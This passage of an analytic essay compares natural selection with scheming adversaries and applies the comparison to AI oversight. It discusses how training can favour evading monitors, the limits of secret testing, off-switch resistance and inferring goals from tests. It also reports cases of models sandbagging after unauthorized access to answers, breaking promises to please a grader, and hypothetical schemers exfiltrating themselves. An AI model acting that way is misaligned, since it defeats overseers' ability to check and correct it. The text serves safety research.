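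This is more than a cause, because we can use it to predict when the behaviour should disappear. If nestmates did a chick no harm, it would gain nothing by throwing them out, and selection would no longer maintain the habit. A coin under the sofa has no such reason for being hard to find, only a cause, since being hard to find doesn't make coins multiply.

Dennett was fond of a rule he credited to the chemist Leslie Orgel: "Evolution is cleverer than you are." The rule is advice to biologists, not a claim that evolution is intelligent. A population that tries many variants will often contain a solution that no one person would have thought of, as Ofria learned when his digital organisms got past his randomized test. The rule has exceptions, though, since the organisms never got past his last test.

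### When it is fair to speak of goals

Biologists often go further and say that an organism wants to spread its genes, or that a parasite has a strategy. Samir Okasha, a philosopher of biology, calls this *agential thinking*. In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), he describes it as deliberately applying the concepts of goals, interests and strategies, which belong first to rational people, to the living world in general. He distinguishes two types. In type 1, the agent is something that evolved, usually an organism, and its traits are its strategies. In type 2, the agent is natural selection itself, often called Mother Nature.

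Type 1 depends on what Okasha calls *unity of purpose*. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains that we can account for a person's actions by her beliefs and wishes only if these are consistent, and that an organism likewise must have a single goal, normally its own fitness. Organisms usually meet this condition, and do so more readily than genes or groups, but they can also fail it. For example, some male mice carry a stretch of DNA that impairs any sperm lacking it. They can therefore pass it to about 90% of their offspring instead of half, although males with two copies are usually sterile or die before birth. We have no good way to say what the mouse is trying to achieve by this.

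Okasha finds type 2 harder to defend. One reason for doubt is that an agent with a goal should at least tend to get closer to it, whereas selection can leave a whole population worse off. Forest trees, for example, compete for light by growing tall trunks. If they all stayed short, they would get the same light with much less wood.

By these standards, "this parasite is trying to get into a mosquito" is defensible shorthand, but "malaria is trying to beat the health service" is not, because the parasites compete with one another and have no common purpose.

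Some philosophers would give up the shorthand as well. As Walter Veit recounts in *Agential thinking*, Peter Godfrey-Smith accused biologists who talk this way of "Darwinian paranoia". Variation, inheritance and unequal reproduction already explain why a test stopped working. Saying that the germ wanted to escape adds no further cause, and it encourages people to see a plot where there was only luck. Dennett replied that Godfrey-Smith had given no illuminating examples or extended argument, and that the phrase was brilliant propaganda against a useful way of thinking. Veit thinks that the dangers are real and that philosophers have rarely discussed them.

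The best defence of the metaphor is that it predicts which countermeasures will fail. If a weed wanted to survive hand weeding, it would look like rice at the stage when the farmer weeds, but it would have no reason to copy rice's roots. If a bacterium wanted to escape a test for one dispensable stretch of DNA, it would lose that stretch. A new test for another dispensable stretch should then fail in the same way, while a test for both should last longer, because the bacterium would have to lose both to escape.

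We can make all of these predictions without the metaphor, by asking which variants would leave the most offspring, and that is why the metaphor works here. It is still a quick way to find the weak points of a plan, because people have a lot of practice imagining what an opponent would do. The metaphor fails when an agent could do something that selection can't. For example, a strategist might give up one malaria gene to prepare for losing the other, and anyone who expected selection to do the same would misread the old Ethiopian samples as evidence of a plan.

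### Whether selection is out to win

The first mark of the Manichaean devil is that he aims at victory and will use any trick to get it. Selection certainly fits the second half of that description. Organisms have escaped their overseers by losing genes, growing upright and playing dead, and the fairness of a method has no bearing on whether it is selected.

The aim of victory fits less well, because a victory is over somebody. The Swedish chlamydia variant gained ground on ordinary chlamydia, which the tests were removing. The harm to patients was a side effect, and the variant would have spread just as well if it had been harmless. Selection can even make a disease milder, which an enemy trying to hurt us would not want. If a germ spreads faster when its host feels well enough to go out, milder strains may replace harsher ones.

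But an overseer can create a contest in which one side's success is the other's failure. If he destroys every faulty variant he detects, a fault survives exactly when he misses it. Within that test, selection favours his failure as steadily as a determined enemy would, but it doesn't favour his failure at anything else.

### Where to draw the line

One position is that intent is essential, so selection is always Augustinian, however it behaves. Wiener's remarks about a "deliberate purpose" suggest this view. The strongest argument for it is that some tactics work only on minds. You can threaten a blackmailer, bargain with him or feed him false information, because he acts on what he expects to happen, but none of this works on barnyard grass. Calling both Manichaean would hide that difference and encourage the witch hunts Wiener feared.

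We often can't tell whether there is an intention. Artiga and Paternotte make this point about monkeys, and it applies equally to language models. A doctor or developer who has to decide today whether to change a test can't wait for that question to be settled.

People who think that only behaviour towards us counts can avoid this problem. On their view, selection is Manichaean whenever its products keep escaping detection and change as our methods improve. Their strongest argument is that motive doesn't affect whether a precaution is worth taking. A laboratory that keeps missing infections, for example, needs a better test whether or not the bacteria intend harm.

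However, what produces the behaviour matters even to someone who cares only about results, because two opponents that have behaved identically so far may behave differently when conditions change. Ofria's organisms stopped reproducing when they received certain numbers as inputs. A program that understood it was being tested might have stopped at the same numbers, and nobody could have told the two apart until Ofria changed the inputs. The organisms then needed new variants to spread before they could pass again, but the program might have recognized the new test immediately.

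The remaining position is that the line is a matter of degree, on several scales at once.

| Opponent | Changes once we find it out | Can invent a trick without trial and error | Represents its opponent | Gains from its opponent's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combination lock | No | No | No | No |
| Barnyard grass | Over generations | No | No | Partly |
| Regret matching at poker | Over many rounds | No | No | Entirely |
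| Language model gaming a test | Sometimes within one attempt | Sometimes | Sometimes | Partly |
| Chess master | Within a game | Yes | Yes | Entirely |

The strongest argument for this view is that the cases can't be ranked on a single scale. Regret matching at poker is more completely opposed to the other player than a language model is to its user, but it doesn't represent that player at all. Labeling each case simply Augustinian or Manichaean would lose this information.

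Treating deception as a matter of degree can still guide action, even though a clinic can't half replace its test, because the columns bear on different decisions. If an opponent changes once we detect it, we have to keep checking matters we thought were settled. If it has a model of us, we also have to be careful about what it can learn of our plans. Barnyard grass calls only for the first precaution, so farmers don't need to hide their weeding plans from it.

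## Where selection falls short of a planning opponent, and which defences follow

Selection cannot prepare for a defence that nobody has used yet. A farmer could publish next year's weeding plans and lose nothing, because barnyard grass changes only when somebody pulls some of it up, whereas a burglar who read a shopkeeper's plans for new locks would be harder to stop. Selection has several other weaknesses of this kind, and each suggests a defence that works well against weeds or germs but might fail against a person.

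### What a selection process can't do

Selection has no foresight, so each step towards an adaptation has to increase reproduction, or at least reduce it very little. Suppose a weed needs two genetic changes to survive a new herbicide, and either change alone makes it leave 10% fewer offspring. Somebody breeding the weed for resistance would accept this loss until they had both changes. In an ordinary field, plants with only one change fall to about a third of their original share in ten generations and an eighth in twenty, so the two changes will probably never occur in the same plant.

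A population can acquire a change by chance before that change is useful. Many malaria parasites in Ethiopia, for example, had already lost the *pfhrp3* gene when rapid tests made that loss useful. But a change is no more likely to arise because it will be useful later.

Selection can also act only on variants that exist, whereas a chess player can answer a move she has never seen before. If a useful mutation occurs once in ten million births, it will take ten thousand generations on average to appear in a population of a thousand, but it will appear about a hundred times per generation in a population of a billion.

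Selection also needs repetition to build up a skill. If a school holds an exam only once, the pupils who happen to know the answers pass. Only a long series of similar exams could select for a talent at passing them. A pupil who has stolen the paper, however, can cheat at the first exam.

A planning opponent can also save a trick for later. A spy may do honest work for ten years in order to see one document. Selection can produce a kind of waiting too. Some cicadas spend 13 or 17 years underground, but they do so because ancestors that waited left offspring over many cycles. Selection can't favour saving a trick for an occasion that has never come up before, because doing so hasn't yet given anyone an advantage.

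Lastly, selection responds to what the overseer does, not to what he knows. Wiener wrote that the Manichaean devil will change his policy if we "show any signs of beginning to discover" it. A person can notice such signs in a careless remark or a purchase order and respond before we act. A selection process changes only when our discovery affects which variants survive. Swedish scientists found the chlamydia variant in 2006, but the two manufacturers didn't bring out tests for a second stretch of DNA until 2008. An opponent who heard about the discovery could have spent those two years preparing for the new tests, but the bacteria were under the same selection as before.

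Selection therefore has Wiener's third mark only in a weaker form. An overseer can study a population of germs indefinitely without causing it to evolve defences. Language models are a partial exception, because developers train them on enormous amounts of text that may include descriptions of the overseer's tests. Training could then give a model information about a test before that test has selected anything.

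### Two drugs at once

Doctors exploit the lack of foresight when they treat an infection with two drugs together. Suppose a patient carries a billion bacteria. One in ten million resists drug A because of a chance mutation, and one in ten million resists drug B. The patient then has about 100 bacteria that resist A and about 100 that resist B. If the mutations are independent, the expected number that resist both is

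1,000,000,000 × 1/10,000,000 × 1/10,000,000 = 0.00001,

or one bacterium among 100,000 such patients.

Now suppose the doctor gives drug A alone and keeps B in reserve. About 100 bacteria survive and grow back to a billion, all of them resistant to A. About 100 of those also resist B, and they survive and multiply when the doctor switches drugs. Neither drug can now treat the infection, though giving both together at the start would almost certainly have cured the patient. Giving the drugs in sequence lets the bacteria build up resistance to one drug at a time, because those that resist only the current drug survive, whereas the combination would have killed them.

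The calculation fails if a single mutation defeats both drugs. If one bacterium in a billion had a pump that expelled both, the expected number of survivors would be 1 instead of 0.00001. The combination also fails if one drug doesn't reach some part of the body, because the bacteria there face only the other drug and can evolve resistance to one drug at a time.

A planning opponent who knew that both drugs were coming would prepare for both before meeting either. The treatment works by removing the benefit of taking the first step towards resistance alone, which would not stop an opponent who could foresee the second step.

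The same idea works for tests that remove faulty variants. In the earlier example, survivors doubled after every round and a hidden variant passed the test 95% of the time, so its line grew by a factor of 1.9 per round. If the overseer adds an independent test that this variant passes only 10% of the time, the factor falls to 0.95 × 0.1 × 2 = 0.19, and the line soon dies out. A variant can then spread only if it is hidden from both tests.

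This defence is less promising in neural network training, because developers usually adjust a failing network instead of destroying it. Suppose two monitors each independently detect a forbidden shortcut 90% of the time, and the model is rewarded only when both miss it. The ordinary shortcut succeeds 1% of the time. A version that always evades one monitor succeeds 10% of the time, so training can favour that version and then a further change that evades the second monitor too, whereas a bacterium resistant to only one of two drugs would be killed by the other. The combination would work as well in training as it does in medicine only if each monitor detected nearly every attempt, so that evading just one brought almost no reward.

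### Leaving some pests alone

Some kinds of cotton and maize make a protein that kills caterpillars. Farmers who grow them often plant some of the ordinary crop nearby as a *refuge*, where caterpillars without resistance to the protein can survive. This slows the spread of resistance.

Suppose a caterpillar survives the protein only if it inherits the resistant version of a gene from both parents, and one in a thousand copies of the gene is resistant. About one caterpillar in a million has two resistant copies. Without a refuge, only these survive, and all their offspring are resistant. With a refuge that feeds 5% of the caterpillars, the rare resistant moths nearly always mate with ordinary ones, and their offspring have one resistant copy and die on the toxic crop. If the moths mate at random, the resistant share of gene copies rises from 0.1% to only 0.102% in the next generation. Resistance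 takes more than fifty generations to become common, or about 250 with a refuge of 20%.

These figures depend heavily on the genetics. If one copy were enough for survival, the resistant share would rise from 0.1% to 1.9% in a single generation, even with the 5% refuge. Moths that could plan would also defeat the refuge, because the resistant ones could seek each other out to mate.

Developers do something slightly similar when they choose not to penalize the faults that a monitor finds. The visible faults remain, which is a drawback, but hidden faults don't gain an advantage over them.

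### Tests that don't do the selecting

A *held-out* test goes further, because the developer keeps its results out of training entirely. According to *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an AI is more likely to exploit a second system that helps check or train it if that helper directly supplies the training signal, or if the AI has *situational awareness*, meaning some understanding of what it is and the situation it is in. Exploitation is less likely if the training process optimises for a goal that is largely independent of the helper's output.

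Those two risks call for different defences. Keeping a test out of training removes the training pressure to evade it, though choosing between models by their test results still selects on the test a little. This defence does not address a model that recognizes the test and has its own reasons to pass.

Randomizing a test makes it harder for selection to produce a trait that works only during the test. Ofria's digital organisms still got past his random inputs, and he stopped them only by tracking whole lineages. Randomness therefore helps most when passing once by luck brings little benefit.

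Secret testing also helps less against a patient opponent. Suppose 1% of a program's opportunities to cheat are secretly tests that always catch cheating, and the program can't tell which. A program with a habit of cheating has a 63% chance of being caught within its first hundred attempts. A planner that needs to cheat only once, and waits until it matters, has a 99% chance of success. To guard against the planner, the overseer would have to test much more often or ensure that no single act can do great harm.

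Stopping the optimization early is the simplest defence, and with heavy-tailed errors it can preserve most of the gains of selection while avoiding the Goodhart losses. It gives selection fewer rounds in which to build up an exploit, and may also prevent training from producing a capable planner. But it doesn't protect against a planner that already exists, because the planner may need no further rounds.

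### Dividing a budget against fire and arson

In *Nature plays with dice*, Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009) worked out the best way to divide a limited budget among several sites that might be harmed by chance or by an attacker. They assumed that each extra unit of spending on a site reduces the damage there by a fixed amount. Against chance, the owner should concentrate the money on the sites where it has the highest impact, but against an attacker, the owner should spread it to lower the possible damage at the most vulnerable sites.

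For example, a cooperative has three grain stores holding 100, 80 and 60 tonnes. It can afford 10 units of protection, and each unit placed at a store saves 5 tonnes if that store burns. The yearly chance of an accidental fire is 1% at each of the two larger stores and 4% at the smallest, which has old wiring. An arsonist would burn whichever store would lose the most grain.

| Units for the large, middle and small stores | Expected yearly loss from accidental fires | Loss if an arsonist strikes |
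|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 10 | 2.2 tonnes | 100 tonnes |
| 7, 3, 0 | 3.7 tonnes | 65 tonnes |
| 4.2, 3.3, 2.5 | 3.3 tonnes | 79 tonnes |

The top row is the best of the three plans against accidents and the worst against arson, while the middle row is the reverse. The bottom row divides the money in proportion to what each store holds, which is never the best choice here. Golany and colleagues likewise found that neither of their solutions matches the common practice of proportional division.

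The arsonist's choice also depends on the cooperative's decision. If the cooperative puts all its money into the small store, the large one becomes a better target. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, object for this kind of reason to analysing terrorism with methods designed for engineered systems. Terrorists, unlike old wiring, can research their options before they decide what to do.

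Rats fall somewhere between the fire and the arsonist. In the first winter they may turn up at any of the stores, more or less by chance. If one store stays badly protected for years, the rats that find it will raise the most young, and most of the infestation will end up there. So a cooperative that rearranges its defences every year can treat rats much as it treats fire, but one that builds for the next thirty years should plan as though the rats will find the weakest point.

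Even then, the rats will concentrate on the store where they can get the most food, which may not be the one the cooperative needs most. An arsonist with a grudge might burn next year's seed corn, whereas rats would eat it only if it were easy to reach.

### Satan's computer

A similar contrast appears in computer security. *Programming Satan's Computer*, by Anderson and Needham, discusses cryptographic protocols, which are fixed exchanges of coded messages that let people or machines prove who they are. Such a protocol may contain only two to five messages, but it is hard to get right because its designer has to assume that an enemy controls the network and can alter any message. Anderson and Needham compare this to programming a computer that gives subtly wrong answers at the worst possible moment. They call it Satan's computer, as opposed to Murphy's, on which things go wrong by accident.

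A protocol from 1982 was supposed to let Alice send Bob a secret key. Alice signed a message containing the key and the time, then encrypted it so that only Bob could open it. But the message didn't name Bob, so after opening it he could encrypt the signed message again for Charlie, who would see Alice's signature and take Bob for Alice until the time limit expired. Nobody noticed this flaw for twelve years, and a related one in a protocol that Needham had helped to design lasted seventeen. Adding the names of the people concerned to the message fixes both flaws.

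Accidents would hardly ever have exposed the 1982 flaw, because random noise on the line almost never turns one valid message into another. Selection probably wouldn't have exposed it either, because Bob gains nothing from opening the message or looking up how to encrypt for Charlie unless he completes the attack.

Other attacks are much easier to stumble on. A large British bank stored each customer's encrypted PIN on the card's magnetic strip but didn't link it to the account number. A criminal found that he could change the account number on his own card to somebody else's and withdraw their money with his own PIN. The attack took a single change and let him take money immediately. He taught it to other criminals, so it spread much as a useful mutation does.

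Anderson and Needham mention surveys of banks and electricity meters in which the great majority of security failures came from people opportunistically exploiting blunders. Criminals are able to plan, but their attacks are often no more sophisticated than those selection would produce. Defences designed against selection should therefore stop many of these attacks, though not the rare one that somebody has planned from start to finish.

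"Programming Satan's Computer" mainly advises designers to be explicit, both in the messages and about the assumptions behind the design. It also suggests that the habits needed for Satan's computer may help with Murphy's. That is plausible for writing a name in a message, which takes almost no effort, but less plausible for habits that take substantial resources. The cooperative in the example would lose two-thirds more grain to fires if it prepared only for arson.

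### Should developers treat training as an adversary?

People who work on AI disagree about which of these attitudes suits training a neural network. The question is difficult because a training process that doesn't plan may still produce a model that does.

*Where Does Adversarial Pressure Come From?*, a forum post, gives a reason to be suspicious of an AI whether or not it is an agent. A safety assumption is either true or false, so a system can't force it to fail. Developers might assume, for instance, that they have removed everything dangerous from the training data. But a learning system's basic task is to find out what is true, and a capable enough system might infer the missing material from the pattern of what was removed. Developers would then wish their system were less capable, which the post counts as an adversarial situation.

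This is a good argument for checking one's assumptions, but it skips the step from finding a flaw to exploiting it. A system that has learned about a flaw will exploit it only if training rewards doing so or if it has an aim that the flaw serves. The post's test is also too broad. It would wrongly count a car's engine as an adversary if the brakes failed, because the driver would then want a less powerful engine.

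The AI researcher Quintin Pope (2023), in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, argues that alignment research is mostly unlike computer security. A security measure that blocks 99% of new attacks will soon block almost none, because attackers adapt to it. But gradient descent, the calculation that adjusts the network, won't adapt to defeat a training technique that produces an AI with acceptable values 99% of the time. Pope accepts that users may attack a finished model and that a badly misaligned AI would be an adversary, but he argues that such an AI can't interfere with the research meant to prevent it, because it doesn't exist yet.

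Pope is right that gradient descent is not an attacker, but a 99% success rate can collapse even without an attacker. Suppose a developer uses the technique to train a hundred models, one of which has bad aims, and releases the model with the highest score. If the bad model scores highest because it is the only one that exploits the scoring program, the developer will release the one failure even though the technique worked on the other 99. Pope's argument holds in the case he specifies, where the developer uses the technique only once.

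The evidence from patches is mixed. Confirmed hacking stayed rare after Xiaomi's repairs, but OpenAI's models got around a patch within days. The training algorithm presumably didn't change after that patch, so Pope could fairly say that it hadn't turned against anyone, but the developers still had to deal with models that adapted.

Pope also warns against drawing lessons about AI from human evolution. Evolution acts on the genome, which sets up how a brain learns, while a person's preferences form mostly during their own lifetime. People who pursue ice cream where their ancestors pursued gazelles have learned afresh in a new environment, so they aren't an example of one trained system behaving differently after training. This is a good objection, but it hardly applies to the missing malaria genes or the upright barnyard grass, which are inherited traits that selection acts on directly, much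 as training acts on a network's settings.

Pope and Nora Belrose later made a bolder argument in "AI is easy to control". According to *Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"*, they claim that if an AI were secretly planning to kill people, gradient descent would detect the planning and make it less likely. This argument relies on the same weakness that stops selection from saving a trick for later. Plotting uses parts of the network that could be doing something useful, so training should remove it.

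How well this works depends on how much scheming lowers the score, because gradient descent responds only to differences in the score. If a tendency to scheme lowers a variant's success by 10% in each round, its share relative to its rivals halves in about seven rounds. If it lowers success by 0.1%, halving takes nearly 700 rounds. If scheming helps the model pass its tests, training will favour it. The argument therefore gives a good reason to doubt that useless scheming would build up during training, but very little reason to doubt that scheming would build up if it improved the score.

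Pope and Belrose put the risk of human extinction from AI at 1%. Steven Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, found many of their arguments interesting but was much more pessimistic. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *unfalsifiable stories of doom*, object that a pessimistic book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares relies on vague theoretical arguments illustrated with parables and analogies. Their objection is fair against anyone who infers from computer security alone that training must be hostile, but it doesn't apply to the exploits developers have recorded in their own training runs.

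### Not building the opponent

Yudkowsky first recommends avoiding the contest. Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle* proposes that designers should never build an advanced AI in a way that brings it into conflict with its operators, instead of creating that conflict and then adding parts to counteract it. If the AI has an off switch, they should first ask how to make the AI want the switch to exist, and only later how to guard it.

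Walls and guards still have a place as a fallback. A nuclear power station has a concrete shell in case the core melts, but its operators still try to prevent a meltdown. Arbital's *Directing, vs. limiting, vs. opposing* gives two ways to apply the principle. The AI can be aligned well enough in some area that the designers don't mind if its search there succeeds, or it can stay out of that area. Trying to make a harmful search fail is only the second line of defence.

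The principle counts against a familiar design in which one part of an AI proposes plans and another part grades them. If the proposing part aims only at high grades, it is searching for bad plans that the grader rates highly as well as for good plans. If it aimed at good plans instead, it would assess the plans themselves rather than look for weaknesses in the grader. Making the grader stricter helps for a while, but it doesn't change what the proposing part aims at.

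The second cook's safety depends on how reliable his own taste is. A character in the dialogue *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* argues that whatever a network learns will have odd flaws that look normal to the AI, and that these become deadly once a powerful AI optimizes over them. The other character answers that this is an empirical claim about how brittle such learning is, and that there is some striking evidence about it. The mathematics of Goodhart effects partly supports both views, since a wide search will find errors but they don't always do much harm.

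It is also difficult in practice to avoid building an opponent. Arbital uses the example of an off switch. If the designers make the AI want a switch to exist, it will want nobody to press it. If they make it want people to press the switch whenever people wish to, it will want people not to wish to. If they make it want to shut down after somebody presses the switch, it may first build another machine to finish its task. An AI with any task has some reason to stay running, so the same problem keeps recurring in new forms. According to Arbital, how to apply the principle is a major open problem.

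Until somebody solves it, the fallback measures matter a good deal. *Useful Does Not Mean Secure* argues that anyone building things among far more powerful optimizers has to spend a lot of extra time securing what they build, or those optimizers will exploit it for their own goals. This is sound advice where such optimizers exist, but it leaves open how much time to spend on security when we are unsure whether they do.

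### What the precautions cost

Wiener's warning against "shadow-boxing with ghosts" applies here too, because guarding against an opponent who isn't there wastes effort. Yudkowsky, writing on Arbital, objects instead to the waste of creating an opponent and then having to guard against it. An AI that searches for a way to escape and doesn't find one has at least used computing power on something its designers didn't want.

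Tricks are common enough in models trained against a checker that simple defences, such as keeping one test out of training or changing a predictable input, are well worth the effort even if the model has no plans. Defending against a patient planner takes much more work, because the overseer has to limit what any single action can do and can't rely on a long record of good behaviour. That extra work is justified once a model can recognize its tests and do serious damage, but not for a program that sorts photographs.

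Wiener also thought that suspicion changes the investigator. A scientist with a detective's habits comes to suspect nature of being disingenuous, and then becomes disingenuous toward nature. In physics this harms only the scientist's own work, because a stone can't detect a trick, but a language model sometimes can. OpenAI's Astra often considered whether the UK institute's challenges were simulated. The more staged situations a model learns about, the more reason it has to treat a real one as staged, so an overseer who relies on fake emergencies should take that risk into account.

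## What can be inferred about an AI's goals from selected behaviour

Developers stage emergencies and other tests because they can't read a model's goals directly and must infer them from its behaviour. Good behaviour reveals less about a model's goals the more likely it would be if the model had some other goal. Selection can raise that likelihood, so the behaviour loses value as evidence even though it looks the same.

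Suppose a developer thinks a model is equally likely to have the goal she intended or one particular rival goal. With the intended goal it would behave well in a certain test 99% of the time, and with the rival goal 30% of the time. If it behaves well, the probability that it has the intended goal is

0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 0.30) = 77%.

Now suppose training has rewarded good behaviour in tests like this one until a model with the rival goal also behaves well 95% of the time. The same observation then gives

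0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 0.95) = 51%.

The model hasn't hidden anything, but a pass is now very weak evidence about its goal. It multiplies the odds in favour of the intended goal by only 1.04, down from 3.3. Even if the tests were independent, the developer would need 29 passes to gain as much confidence as one pass used to give her. Similar tests usually aren't independent, because whatever leads a model to pass one will probably lead it to pass the next. A failure would still be informative. It would happen 1% of the time with the intended goal and 5% of the time with the rival, so it would lower the probability of the intended goal from 50% to 17%.

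There may also be several rival goals. *What goals will AIs have?* lists, among others, a distorted version of the written goals, reward itself, and things that happened to go along with reward in training, such as knowledge or power. Suppose the developer gave the intended goal and three rivals a 25% chance each. If a model with the intended goal would always pass, and a model with any of the rivals would pass 95% of the time, a pass would raise the probability of the intended goal to just under 26%.

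*Alignment by Socialization* (2026) points out that selection acts only on what an agent does. It models an agent with two objectives, one of which is its task. In a sandbox (a closed test environment), selection favours always doing the task, whatever objectives the agent's designers gave it. Training can therefore raise how often an agent does its task from 30% to 95% of the time without changing its rival goal.

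### Three explanations for a clean record

Imagine a model that checks a company's expense claims. The auditors have never caught it approving a false one.

Perhaps the model's goal calls for the same actions as the intended one. A model whose goal is accurate accounts and one whose goal is satisfied auditors will both reject false claims, provided the auditors can recognize them. To tell them apart, the company needs a claim that is false but would satisfy the auditors. A model with the second goal would approve it and would have no reason to hide the approval.

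The record could also be clean because of selected concealment. If the auditors only read claims over £50, training may have removed the model's bad habits with large claims and left a habit of approving anything small. This can happen without the model knowing which claims the auditors read. When the auditors start reading small claims, they will find many more errors. Telling the model about the change beforehand shouldn't make much difference, because the habit doesn't depend on what the model believes about the audit.

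A deliberately deceptive model recognizes that a claim is false, approves it anyway and words its report so that the auditors won't notice. If it learned that the auditors would start reading small claims on Monday, it could stop approving false ones that day without further training.

That last observation isn't conclusive by itself. An honest but careless model might also take more care with small claims after being told that they matter. A model could also have a trained reflex to the word "audit", just as Ofria's digital organisms stopped reproducing when they received certain numbers. The company can check for a reflex by giving the news in an unfamiliar form. To rule out carelessness, it needs evidence that the model had recognized the claims as false.

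Sometimes a model's written reasoning provides that evidence. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites a case from Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos. The model had gained unauthorized access to the correct answers and then submitted a deliberately worse solution, writing that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". If that was its real reason, it meant to mislead anyone who checked.

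### Motives that get themselves selected

When several goals fit an AI's behaviour, it helps to know which of them training is likely to produce. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, propose that an AI will tend to have motivations that make it behave in ways that get those motivations selected.

Mallen and Shlegeris's basic unit is the *cognitive pattern*, which is any computation inside the AI that influences its actions. Training strengthens the patterns behind high-scoring actions and weakens the others. A *motivation* is a pattern that favours actions it predicts will lead to some result. They use the word to predict behaviour and don't claim that a network contains a separate part that corresponds to a motive.

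To apply the model, one draws a causal diagram and asks whether pursuing a given result would also lead to selection. In the main example, a coding AI's reward is the number of tests it passes plus a score from a reward model. Suppose 3 of 100 tests contain mistakes, so a correct program fails them. An AI motivated to write correct programs will pass 97, while one motivated to pass tests can pass all 100, so training slightly favours the second motivation.

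Whether training strengthens a goal can also depend on what the AI is able to do. Suppose a model's goal is a high number in the file where developers record its rewards. If the model can get one only by passing tests, training will strengthen this goal. If it can edit the file, doing so raises the number but doesn't change the reward used in training, so training doesn't strengthen the goal.

Mallen and Shlegeris describe three sorts of motivation that would do as well as possible in their example:

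- *Fitness-seekers* want to be selected, or want something very close to it, such as reward.
- *Schemers* want something that being selected would make possible. A model that wants as many paperclips as possible in the long run might earn high scores so that developers will deploy it.
- A *kludge* is a patchwork of narrow motivations, perhaps one for each kind of task, which together earn as much reward as a single broad one.

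Different motivations could produce identical behaviour in training, so the observed behaviour would be about equally likely under each. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* notes that these motivations could lead to radically different outcomes once the AI is in use. It also acknowledges an important omission, which is that an AI might change its motivations by reflecting on them. We can't infer from selection on past behaviour where such reflection would lead.

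### Fitness-seeking compared with scheming

Many discussions of AI risk focus on reward-seekers and schemers. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that anyone who finds reward-seekers plausible should also find closely related kinds of model plausible, and that the risks differ between kinds.

A related type is the *influence-seeker*, whose goal is for its own patterns to keep their influence. Mallen and Shlegeris explain how an *honest test* could distinguish it from a reward-seeker. Developers credibly offer the model a high reward for doing something harmful. A reward-seeker accepts, even if it knows that the developers will then try to train the tendency out of it. An influence-seeker refuses to avoid revealing its goal. A schemer would probably refuse too, as would a model with the intended goal. Accepting is therefore strong evidence of reward-seeking, but refusing doesn't rule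 out the most worrying possibility.

The distinction matters because a fitness-seeker may be less dangerous than a schemer. One commenter on the original post argues that a fitness-seeker would more likely than not behave in deployment much as it did in training, and that its unwanted aims are probably limited in scope and time. A schemer has a reason to change its behaviour as soon as it has enough power. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* compares such limited aims to hunger. Selection made our ancestors care a great deal about food, but feeding people is now fairly cheap. Developers might likewise give a model the approval it wants, so that it has no reason to escape their control to get it. This wouldn't work for a model with an unlimited aim, such as making as many paperclips as possible.

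Training could also remove scheming, because schemers might act in ways that reduce their chance of deployment. According to Mallen and Shlegeris, a schemer might do deliberately poor work on safety research, try to copy itself off the developers' computers, or mistake a staged opportunity to attack for a real one. Schemers may therefore not be quite as fit as they appear in the simple diagram.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

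Højmark and colleagues found a way to distinguish models that follow their *grader*, the automated process that scores their answers, from those that follow their users or developers. Both kinds do the same thing when the grader rewards what the developers want, so the researchers changed what the model believed about the grader. They also describe the work in a shorter article, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*.

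One experiment used two ways of building a list in the programming language Python: a compact one-line form and an explicit loop. Neither is the right answer. The procedure had four steps:

1. The researchers described a fictional world in which the grader rewards the compact form and users prefer the loop.
2. A language model turned the description into thousands of documents, such as memos, news articles and textbooks.
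3. The researchers trained one copy of the model under study on these documents, and another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
4. They gave both copies the same programming tasks and counted how often each used the compact form.

The measure is the gap between how often the two copies use the compact form. If the first used it 70% of the time and the second 20%, the gap would be 50 points in the grader's favour. A model that followed its users would produce a gap in the other direction.

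Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would be simpler, but a model might disbelieve it or suspect a test. The documents describe only what people or graders prefer, never how AI models behave, so a model can't produce the effect just by imitating them.

The researchers set two authorities against each other because an earlier version of the experiment with only one had failed. In that version, they trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents saying that European law required the compact form. The model reasoned that the leadership must support European law and switched to the compact form. An observer who saw only the switch might have concluded that the model cared about European law.

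To validate the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, each to please a known authority: users, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On a set of short Python tasks, the gaps correctly identified the authority each time. They also tested a version that other researchers had trained to reward-hack. Its average gap in the grader's favour was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

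The main results come from several stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the gap in the grader's favour tended to grow during training. When the researchers set users, the leadership and European law against one another, the gaps changed comparatively little, so the model hadn't just become more responsive to authority in general.

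In a further experiment, on honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a restricted tool, and then needed that tool to finish its task. One set of documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other set reversed this.

| Stage of training | Promises broken when the grader is said to reward finishing | Promises broken when the grader is said to reward honesty |
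|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

An overseer who ran only the version in the last column would have seen broken promises fall from 24% to 9% and might have concluded that training was making the model more honest, but the other column suggests the opposite. Late in training, the model's honesty depended mostly on what it believed the grader would reward.

At the early stage, both sets of documents made the model break fewer promises than it had before reading either. Højmark and colleagues suspect that so much text about honesty brings honesty to mind, whoever is said to want it. Since both sets discuss honesty, the difference between the columns is better evidence than any single percentage. The effect also appeared in a second test, in which the model could avoid trouble by falsifying reports to a regulator. But the method can't show whether a model wants the grader's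 approval for its own sake or to protect some other aim.

The effect also doesn't seem to be universal. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, a researcher writing as vigji (2026) tried to repeat the study on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't find the effect. The two models differ in many ways, so this doesn't refute the o3 result, but it is a good reason not to assume that every such training run produces a reward-seeker.

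### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

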